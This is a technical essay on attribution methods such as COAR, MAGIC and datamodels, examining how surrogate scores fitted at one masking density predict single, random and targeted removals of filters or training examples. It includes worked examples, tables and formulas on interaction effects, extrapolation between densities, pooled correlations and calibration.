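For GPT-2, the predictions became more accurate as the masks removed fewer units, even though this took the masks further from the fraction used in the fit. One would expect this if interactions cause much of the error. If units interact only in pairs, the variance that a linear surrogate misses shrinks roughly with the square of the fraction removed, while the variance it can explain shrinks only in proportion to that fraction.

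Phi-2 showed no such gain, possibly because of noise in its coefficients. Its regression used 100,000 masks to estimate 55,552 coefficients, which is fewer than two masks per coefficient, compared with about three for GPT-2. This kind of noise doesn't shrink when the test masks remove fewer units.

Even the lightest masks remove hundreds of components at once, so the GPT-2 trend may not hold for the removal of a single one. The constant also can't be inferred from the correlations, for the reason given above.

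A comparison on the ImageNet ResNet-50 is more informative because Shah and colleagues measured the effect of removing each filter on its own. They summed these effects to predict the output with 5% of the filters removed. The average correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR scores fitted at that fraction.

These two figures put a rough limit on how similar the two kinds of score can be. The error of the best linear surrogate is uncorrelated with every linear function of the mask, so any other linear predictor's correlation with the output equals its correlation with the best surrogate multiplied by the best surrogate's correlation with the output. Since COAR reaches a correlation of 0.65 with the output, the best surrogate must reach at least that. The single-removal predictions, which reach 0.34, can therefore have a correlation of at most 0.34/0.65, or about 0.52, with those of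 the best surrogate. By the result that Chen and colleagues use, the correlation between the two lists of scores has the same limit.

The limit is approximate because both figures are averages over many images. Still, it suggests that the coefficients at p = 0.95 poorly predict the effect of removing a single filter in this network, even though sampling removes only 5% of the filters. The scores change a great deal between removing 5% of the filters and removing one.

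COAR isn't needed to find the effect of removing one component. The same mask always gives the same output, so one run per component is enough, plus one of the intact network. For the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, that is 22,721 runs, while the COAR fit used 100,000. Single removals would also have taken fewer runs than the regression in both language models. COAR's extra runs are useful only for predicting the effect of removing many components at once.

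### Training data and exact gradients

Single removals are much harder to measure for training data, because leaving out an image and retraining once mostly measures the randomness of training.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the noise by fixing every random choice in training, such as the initial weights and the data order. They ask how one specific model would have differed if trained on other data, which they call single-model attribution. Averaging the answers over several random seeds would give the effect on the learning algorithm in general.

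MAGIC gives each training example a weight, which is 1 in the full dataset and 0 if the example is missing. Instead of fitting a surrogate to masks, it calculates exactly how fast the output changes as each weight begins to fall from 1. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is the sum of their rates. This prediction is also a tangent plane, but it touches the output at the full training set, so it involves no extrapolation from a lower density.

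The rate of change at a weight of 1 may differ from the effect of reducing the weight to 0, because a trained network's output is generally not linear in the weight of an example. Ilyas and Engstrom require training to be smooth, so that a small change in the weights changes the gradient only slightly. Many standard training routines don't meet this condition and must be modified first. Fixing the random seed isn't enough for these routines, because leaving out one image could change the course of training for reasons that have little to do with what the image shows.

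The MAGIC paper tested its predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size without rescaling.

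By the argument used for the ResNet-50, a linear predictor that has a correlation of 0.96 with the output must have a correlation of at least 0.96 with the best linear surrogate. So MAGIC's gradients must be very similar to the ideal coefficients at p = 0.99, if we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one and ignore the averaging over test images. Near the full CIFAR-10 training set, the scores seem to depend very little on density. The ResNet-50's filters behaved quite differently, though the masks there removed a share five times as large.

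This is good evidence for MAGIC on small random removals, but a 1% subset of CIFAR-10 contains 500 images, and an error in one image's score could easily go unnoticed in a sum of 500 scores. A direct test would leave out one image at a time, keep the rest of training fixed, and compare each change in the loss with the prediction. Since training is deterministic, each image needs only one run, and a few hundred images with high, low and typical scores would probably be enough.

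MAGIC requires a separate pass back through the whole training run for each prediction researchers want to explain, which limits how widely they can use it. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of passes by measuring combinations of predictions and reconstructing the individual scores. They find that the combinations that minimize the squared error of the scores differ from those that maximize the linear datamodeling score. The squared-error combinations are better for estimating the size of single-removal effects, because the linear datamodeling score is based on correlation and doesn't measure whether the sizes are right.

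### Extrapolating from two densities

A researcher with surrogates at two densities can try to correct for the gap. The method below follows from the slope formula and is a derivation, not a tested procedure. If the coefficient changes in a straight line between p and a higher density q, and continues to do so up to 1, then

bᵢ(1) = bᵢ(q) + [(1 − q)/(q − p)] · [bᵢ(q) − bᵢ(p)].

For p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the formula gives twice the score at 0.9 minus the score at 0.8. In the three-unit example, each B scores 0.2 at p = 0.8 and 0.1 at p = 0.9, so the formula gives 0, which is correct. A scores 0.3 at both densities, so the formula also gives 0.3. The formula is exact whenever units interact only in pairs.

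The correction makes the scores noisier because it doubles the error in one score and adds the error in the other. Under constant noise, with the masks split equally between the two densities, the standard error is about three times that of a single fit at p = 0.9 with the same total number of masks. Running all of the masks at p = 0.99 would give about the same standard error. Each B would then score 0.01, nearly as good as 0. For one of five complements, where the true effect is 1, the direct fit would give 0.96 and the extrapolation 0.90. So there is little reason to run new masks at 0.8 and 0.9 for this purpose if the system can be sampled at 0.99.

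Extrapolation makes more sense when the fits already exist. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues have surrogates at p = 0.5 and p = 0.75, so doubling the score at 0.75 and subtracting the score at 0.5 requires no further training. With their numbers of networks, the standard error would be about 2.3 times that of the score at 0.75 alone. But the constant has to be right in both fits before they are combined, since the formula would double one error and subtract the other. The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients by different amounts at different densities, and the formula would extrapolate that difference as if it were an effect of density.

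Even without these complications, scores may not change linearly with p. Suppose an image's value is inversely proportional to the size of the training set, as the scaling law of Covert and colleagues allows, and its true single-removal effect is 1. Its scores are then 2 at p = 0.5 and 1.33 at p = 0.75, and linear extrapolation gives 0.67, which is as far from the true value as the uncorrected 1.33. With an exponent of 1.5, the score at 0.75 is 1.54 and the extrapolated value is 0.25, so the correction increases the error. Extrapolating the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of p would be exact for both exponents, but it doesn't work for scores that are zero or change sign. A fit at a third value of p would help to show whether a straight line or a power law is closer, provided that the noise is small enough to tell them apart.

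## Predicting large and targeted removals

A random removal takes an arbitrary share of the units, while a targeted removal takes a chosen set, such as the forty training images with the highest scores. A linear surrogate adds up coefficients in both cases, but the effects of the two removals depend on different parts of the multilinear extension F, so a surrogate can predict one well and the other badly.

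### Removing a chosen set step by step

Let R be the chosen set. Suppose that each member of R is present with chance t, while every unit outside R is present for certain. As t falls from 1 to 0, the mean output moves from that of the intact system to that of the system without R. By the chain rule,

f(intact) − f(without R) = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ Dᵢ(t) dt, summed over the units i in R,

where Dᵢ(t) is the mean effect of adding unit i when each other member of R is present with chance t and all the units outside R are in place.

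A coefficient at density p averages over different masks, in which units outside R are as likely to be missing as units inside it. Therefore, no uniform density reproduces this path, although the coefficients at some density may happen to sum to the right total.

In the three-unit example, removing B1 and B2 leaves A in place throughout. Each B matters only when the other is missing, so both have D(t) = 1 − t. The sum is 2(1 − t), and its integral is 1, the true drop. The coefficients at p = 0.5 also added up to 1, and this was not pure luck. If units interact only in pairs, the predicted drop minus the true drop is

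(2p − 1) · I_in − (1 − p) · I_out,

where I_in is the sum of the interactions between pairs inside R, and I_out is the sum of those between a member of R and a unit outside it. The first term is zero at p = 0.5 and the second at p = 1. The two Bs interact only with each other, so half is exactly right for them. In a small random set, most of a unit's interactions are with units outside the set, which favours a density close to 1. A set of near-duplicates probably interacts mostly within itself, which favours a density closer to one half.

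The errors grow with group size. The table shows the predicted effect of removing a whole group of k substitutes or k complements when the true effect is 1, and the density at which the prediction would be right.

| Group size k | Substitutes, p = 0.5 | Substitutes, p = 0.95 | Right density for substitutes | Complements, p = 0.5 | Complements, p = 0.95 | Right density for complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
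| 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 2.71 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.00003 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 4.07 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 6.30 | 0.77 |

At p = 0.95, the surrogate gives the substitutes almost no credit. It counts the complements' joint output several times, because each complement gets nearly full credit for it.

For some systems, no density gives the right total. Heidari and colleagues analyse queries that a model answers correctly only if its training data include at least one source for each of several facts. Take two facts with three interchangeable sources each, and let the output be 1 if the data cover both. Removing all three sources of one fact from the full dataset lowers the output by 1. The surrogate predicts a drop of

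3(1 − p)² · [1 − (1 − p)³],

which is 0.66 at p = 0.1, 0.66 at p = 0.5 and 0.03 at p = 0.9. Its maximum is 0.98, near p = 0.26. Only low densities often produce masks that lack all the sources of one fact, but those masks often lack the other fact too, and then the query fails whatever happens to the first. In the real removal, the sources of the other fact all stay.

### Random removals of filters

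When a share q is removed at random, the best density for fitting depends on whether the researcher wants to estimate the average drop in output or predict which removals of that size will do the most damage. The average drop, divided by q, is the mean slope of output against density between 1 − q and 1, so coefficients fitted near the middle, at 1 − q/2, should add up to about the right drop. For predicting which removals will do the most damage, the best density is 1 − q, because the surrogate fitted there has the smallest squared error on such masks. For a removal of 20%, the two densities are 0.9 and 0.8. The fit at 0.8 also gets the average drop right if the researcher uses it, with its intercept, to predict the output and then subtracts that prediction from the measured output of the intact system.

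The published COAR tests check how well the scores predict which removals do the most damage. Shah and colleagues fitted scores for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 10% of the filters removed, then tested them on new random masks. The average correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.74 with 10% removed, 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%.

This small decline may occur because the coefficients change between 10% and 15%, or because the outputs of more heavily ablated networks are harder for any linear surrogate to predict. Fitting a second surrogate at 15% would help to distinguish these explanations.

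Shah and colleagues fit two sets of scores for the ImageNet ResNet-50, one with 5% of the filters removed and the other with 10%, then tested both over a range of fractions. The 5% scores predicted better when the test masks removed few filters, and the 10% scores did better when the masks removed many.

Noise alone would not easily produce this crossover. As the previous section explained, a surrogate's correlation with the output equals its correlation with the best surrogate at the test fraction times the best surrogate's correlation with the output. If the best coefficients were the same at every fraction, the less noisy set of scores would predict better at every test fraction. The crossover is therefore good evidence that the best coefficients change with density, even between p = 0.95 and p = 0.90.

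A mismatch between the fitting and test fractions seems to lower the correlation moderately over this range. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on chest radiographs, Shah and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7 with 5% removed, the fraction used for fitting, and 0.6 with 10% removed. Some of that drop would probably remain after refitting at 10%. For GPT-2, the correlation was higher on masks that removed less than those used in the fit, so a test fraction can be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the fit. Comparing two fits at the same test fraction is therefore more informative than testing one fit at several.

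### Adding up single removals

Someone who has measured the effect of each removal on its own could add these effects up instead of fitting a regression. Shah and colleagues used this as a baseline, predicting a masked network's output from the summed scores of the filters it kept. In the previous section's comparison, these sums reached a correlation of 0.34 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, and COAR reached 0.65.

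The printed formula for the baseline subtracts the intact output from the ablated output. Summing these scores over the kept filters would give predictions in the wrong direction, so the positive correlation suggests that the code uses the opposite sign.

The 5% test favours COAR, because COAR was fitted at that fraction. But COAR also beat the baseline at every other fraction that Shah and colleagues tested. Extra compute does not explain the difference either. On ImageNet, COAR still did better with a fifth of its masks, which took 20,000 runs, fewer than the 22,721 needed to measure every filter's single-removal effect.

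Interactions between filters are the most likely explanation, since only the COAR scores account for the other filters that a 5% mask removes. A correlation of 0.65 still leaves about 58% of the variance in output across random removals unexplained.

The baseline also sets the intercept to zero, which doesn't affect the correlation but means that its predictions can't be read as actual output values. In the three-unit example, the single-removal effects are 0.3, 0 and 0, so the baseline predicts an intact output of 0.3 instead of the true 1.3. Subtracting the effects of the removed units from the measured intact output avoids this error, but still predicts no loss from removing both Bs.

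### Random removals of training examples

MAGIC's scores for training data also describe the intact system, since they are exact derivatives at the full training set. Ilyas and Engstrom tested them on random removals of between 1% and 20% of the data. The rank correlation was close to 1 for the smallest removals and fell as the removals grew, which they attribute to curvature.

As with the ResNet-18, the fall could come from coefficients that change with density or from outputs that no linear surrogate can predict well. The correlation above 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues found on random halves of CIFAR-10 might favor the first explanation, but it is for averages over 100 networks, and averaging may well smooth out irregularities that remain in the single run MAGIC predicts.

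The choice of test fraction can therefore decide which method looks best. Tests on random halves favour surrogates fitted at p = 0.5, while tests that remove 1% favour derivatives at the full dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC, whose correlations stayed below 0.4. The test fraction doesn't explain MAGIC's lead over these two methods, because they approximate the same kind of derivative as MAGIC, using less computation.

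### Removing chosen training images

Ilyas and colleagues ran the most extensive test of targeted removals. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 FMoW images, they chose training images to remove, retrained without them, and compared the change in the target's margin with the sum of the removed images' coefficients. The removed sets ranged from 10 to 1,280 images for CIFAR-10. They chose them by several rules:

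- the images with the largest coefficients
- the images with the most negative coefficients
- the images closest to the target by influence functions or TracIn, two gradient-based estimates of a training example's effect
- the images closest to the target in a trained network's internal representation

They usually trained 20 networks for each removal, and 10 for the sets chosen by the rival methods. The CIFAR-10 reference value was the average margin of 10,000 networks trained on all the images.

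The surrogates came from random 50% subsets of CIFAR-10 and random 75% subsets of FMoW. Across all removals, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for FMoW, and the Pearson correlations were 0.96 and 0.90.

These results are surprisingly good for surrogates fitted without any training sets close to full size. By the pair formula, a fit at p = 0.5 has no error from interactions inside the removed set, but it is off by half of the total interaction between that set and the rest of the dataset. The high correlations suggest either that those outside interactions were weak or that they changed all the effects by roughly the same proportion.

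Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues bears on interactions inside the removed set R. They removed the images in R, kept a random half of the rest, and compared the resulting networks with networks trained on a random half of the full dataset. The units outside R now have a density of 0.5, as in the fit, so with pair interactions the error is a quarter of I_in and no longer includes the I_out term. The surrogates still predicted the changes. The two experiments have opposite weaknesses, so success in both is more convincing than in either alone.

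The scores also worked well for finding the smallest set of training images whose removal flips a prediction. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing fewer than 40 images was enough for a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images. The best rival ranking would have needed more than 600 removals. This search depends on the order of the scores, not their size, because retraining shows when the prediction flips.

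When Ilyas and colleagues removed very large numbers of high-scoring images, up to 10,240 or about 20% of CIFAR-10, the actual changes scattered more widely around the surrogates' predictions, although the overall correlation stayed high. The largest removal is bigger than two whole classes, so it probably includes most of the images that could substitute for one another. The formula for substitutes implies that adding up separate scores is especially unreliable in that case.

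When the main comparison was repeated with surrogates fitted at other densities, every density gave a strong correlation, but each was better at predicting some kinds of removal and worse at others. The paper doesn't specify which density suits which kind, so the experiment supports the view that density matters but doesn't show how to choose it.

### What pooling does to a correlation

The correlation of 0.96 for removing chosen training images cannot be compared directly with the 0.74 for removing random filters, because the two were computed differently. For the 0.96, Ilyas and colleagues pool removals of very different sizes across many targets, including sets expected to help the target and sets expected to harm it. For the 0.74, Shah and colleagues compute a correlation for each image over removals of one size, then average over images.

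Pooling removals of different sizes can produce a high correlation even if the scores contain little information. Suppose the actual and predicted drops per removed image each vary between targets by a typical factor of about 1.6, and the two are unrelated. For removals of any one size, the correlation is zero. If eight sizes are pooled, doubling from 10 to 1,280 images, the logarithms of the predicted and actual drops have a correlation of 0.91, only because removing more images usually has a larger effect.

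Ilyas and colleagues report that the correlation was even higher within any single selection rule, so mixing rules can't be the main explanation. But each rule still covers a wide range of removal sizes. Their search for images whose removal flips a prediction is stronger evidence, because it compares rankings by how many images must be removed under each.

In a further test, they removed images that influence functions or TracIn rated as harmful to the target. These removals had much smaller effects, and the correlation was lower, though still high. A narrower range of effects would lower the correlation even if the typical error stayed the same. Computing the correlation separately for each removal size would show how well the scores distinguish between sets of the same size.

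### Choosing filters to remove

In their editing experiments, Shah and colleagues remove targeted model components. They score each filter by comparing its average COAR coefficient on the images they want to change with its average on reference images, then remove the filters with the most extreme scores. There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose eight of the ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, too many to test them all.

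Shah and colleagues used the scores to find sets of filters whose removal had large and specific effects. Removing eight filters cut the ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. They also tried to reduce the effect of a trigger planted in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a small blue square that made the network classify images as aeroplanes. Removing 25 filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%, and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than one percentage point.

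Scores fitted on masks that removed hundreds or thousands of filters were therefore useful for removing eight or 25. These edits needed only a good ranking of the filters with the highest or lowest scores. Shah and colleagues tune the number of filters to remove, for instance on validation images, so the predicted size of the effect didn't have to be right. Averaging over ten or more images also reduces the noise in a filter's score. A researcher could test whether the fitting fraction helped by making the same edits with single-removal effects or with scores fitted at another fraction.

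*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the *top-k drop* to evaluate rankings at the extremes and the linear datamodeling score for arbitrary sets of sources. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of a language model's answer when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. A method could do well on the top-k drop by finding a few important sources and still rank the remaining thousands badly.

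### When a better fit makes worse predictions

Heidari and colleagues showed how far a surrogate's accuracy on random subsets can diverge from its accuracy on a targeted removal. They trained small transformers to chain arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The units were 24 groups of training data, and several groups taught the same step. They fitted different surrogates to the results of training on 1,024 subsets, then tested each surrogate on unseen subsets and on the removal of every group that taught one required step.

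| Surrogate | Normalised squared error, unseen subsets | Root-mean-square error, joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| With pair interactions | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| With interactions of up to three groups, ridge penalty | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| With a few selected interactions of up to three groups | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Radial basis function kernel | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.395 |

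The surrogate with a few selected interactions had less than half the error of the linear surrogate on unseen subsets, but more than twice the error of the linear surrogate on the joint removal. A researcher who chose between them by their fit to random subsets would have picked the one that predicted the joint removal less accurately.

This is probably because the surrogate has to extrapolate from the sampled subsets. A triple interaction affects the output only when all three groups are present, which may be rare in those subsets. Near the full dataset every triple is complete, so every error in the triple coefficients enters the prediction. Pair interactions improved both measures, and the tensor train, which can represent interactions among many groups with relatively few parameters, was best on both. More flexible surrogates can therefore help predict targeted removals, but a good fit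 to random subsets doesn't guarantee that they will.

*GRASP* (2026) similarly argues that summed scores are brittle for collections with duplicates and clusters of related documents, because they treat examples as independent. It adds a term for interactions between training examples and measures the benefit with the linear datamodeling score over sampled removals. The results of Heidari and colleagues suggest testing such a surrogate separately on removing an entire cluster.

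### Getting the size of the effect right

The results above don't show that the predictions have the right size, because correlation ignores scale. *LoRIF* (2026) retrains a language model without each of 50 training sequences in turn and computes a rank correlation for each query. According to the paper, this metric doesn't require scores for different queries to share a scale. It is therefore suitable for testing a ranking, but not for testing predictions of how much the loss will rise.

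Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC, unlike MAGIC's, had the wrong order of magnitude, and they rescaled those predictions to fit on the same plot as the true losses.

Density is another source of such errors. CIFAR-10 accuracy depends much more on the amount of data at p = 0.5 than near the full dataset. Interpolating between the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues report gives a slope of about 17 percentage points per unit of density at p = 0.5. With independent masks, the coefficients of a surrogate for accuracy would add up to this slope. They would imply that removing a random quarter of the full dataset lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, but the actual loss is 1.2. Correlations over removals of one size can't reveal this error or the shared constant that fixed-size masks leave undetermined.

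The net error for the highest-scoring images could be an overestimate or an underestimate. Under Covert and colleagues' scaling law, with exponents between 1 and 1.5, scores from half-size training sets are 2 to 2.8 times as large as they should be for the full set. Selecting the largest estimates also favours images whose scores are too high by chance. But the L1 penalty shrinks every coefficient, and the formula for large groups of substitutes implies that the sum of their scores is too small.

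Calibration matters most when the outcome depends on a threshold. Ilyas and colleagues used their retraining results to interpolate how many images they had to remove to flip each prediction. Removing exactly that many flipped only 67% of the predictions, while removing 20% more flipped 92%. A predicted effect that is off by a factor of two could therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion about a particular image.

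A researcher can rescale the predictions by carrying out a few removals of the intended kind and size, then multiplying every prediction by the factor that best fits the results. This works only if the predictions are all off by roughly the same factor. At p = 0.95, the surrogate predicts a tenth of the true effect of removing a pair of substitutes and nearly twice the true effect of removing a pair of complements, so no single factor can correct both.
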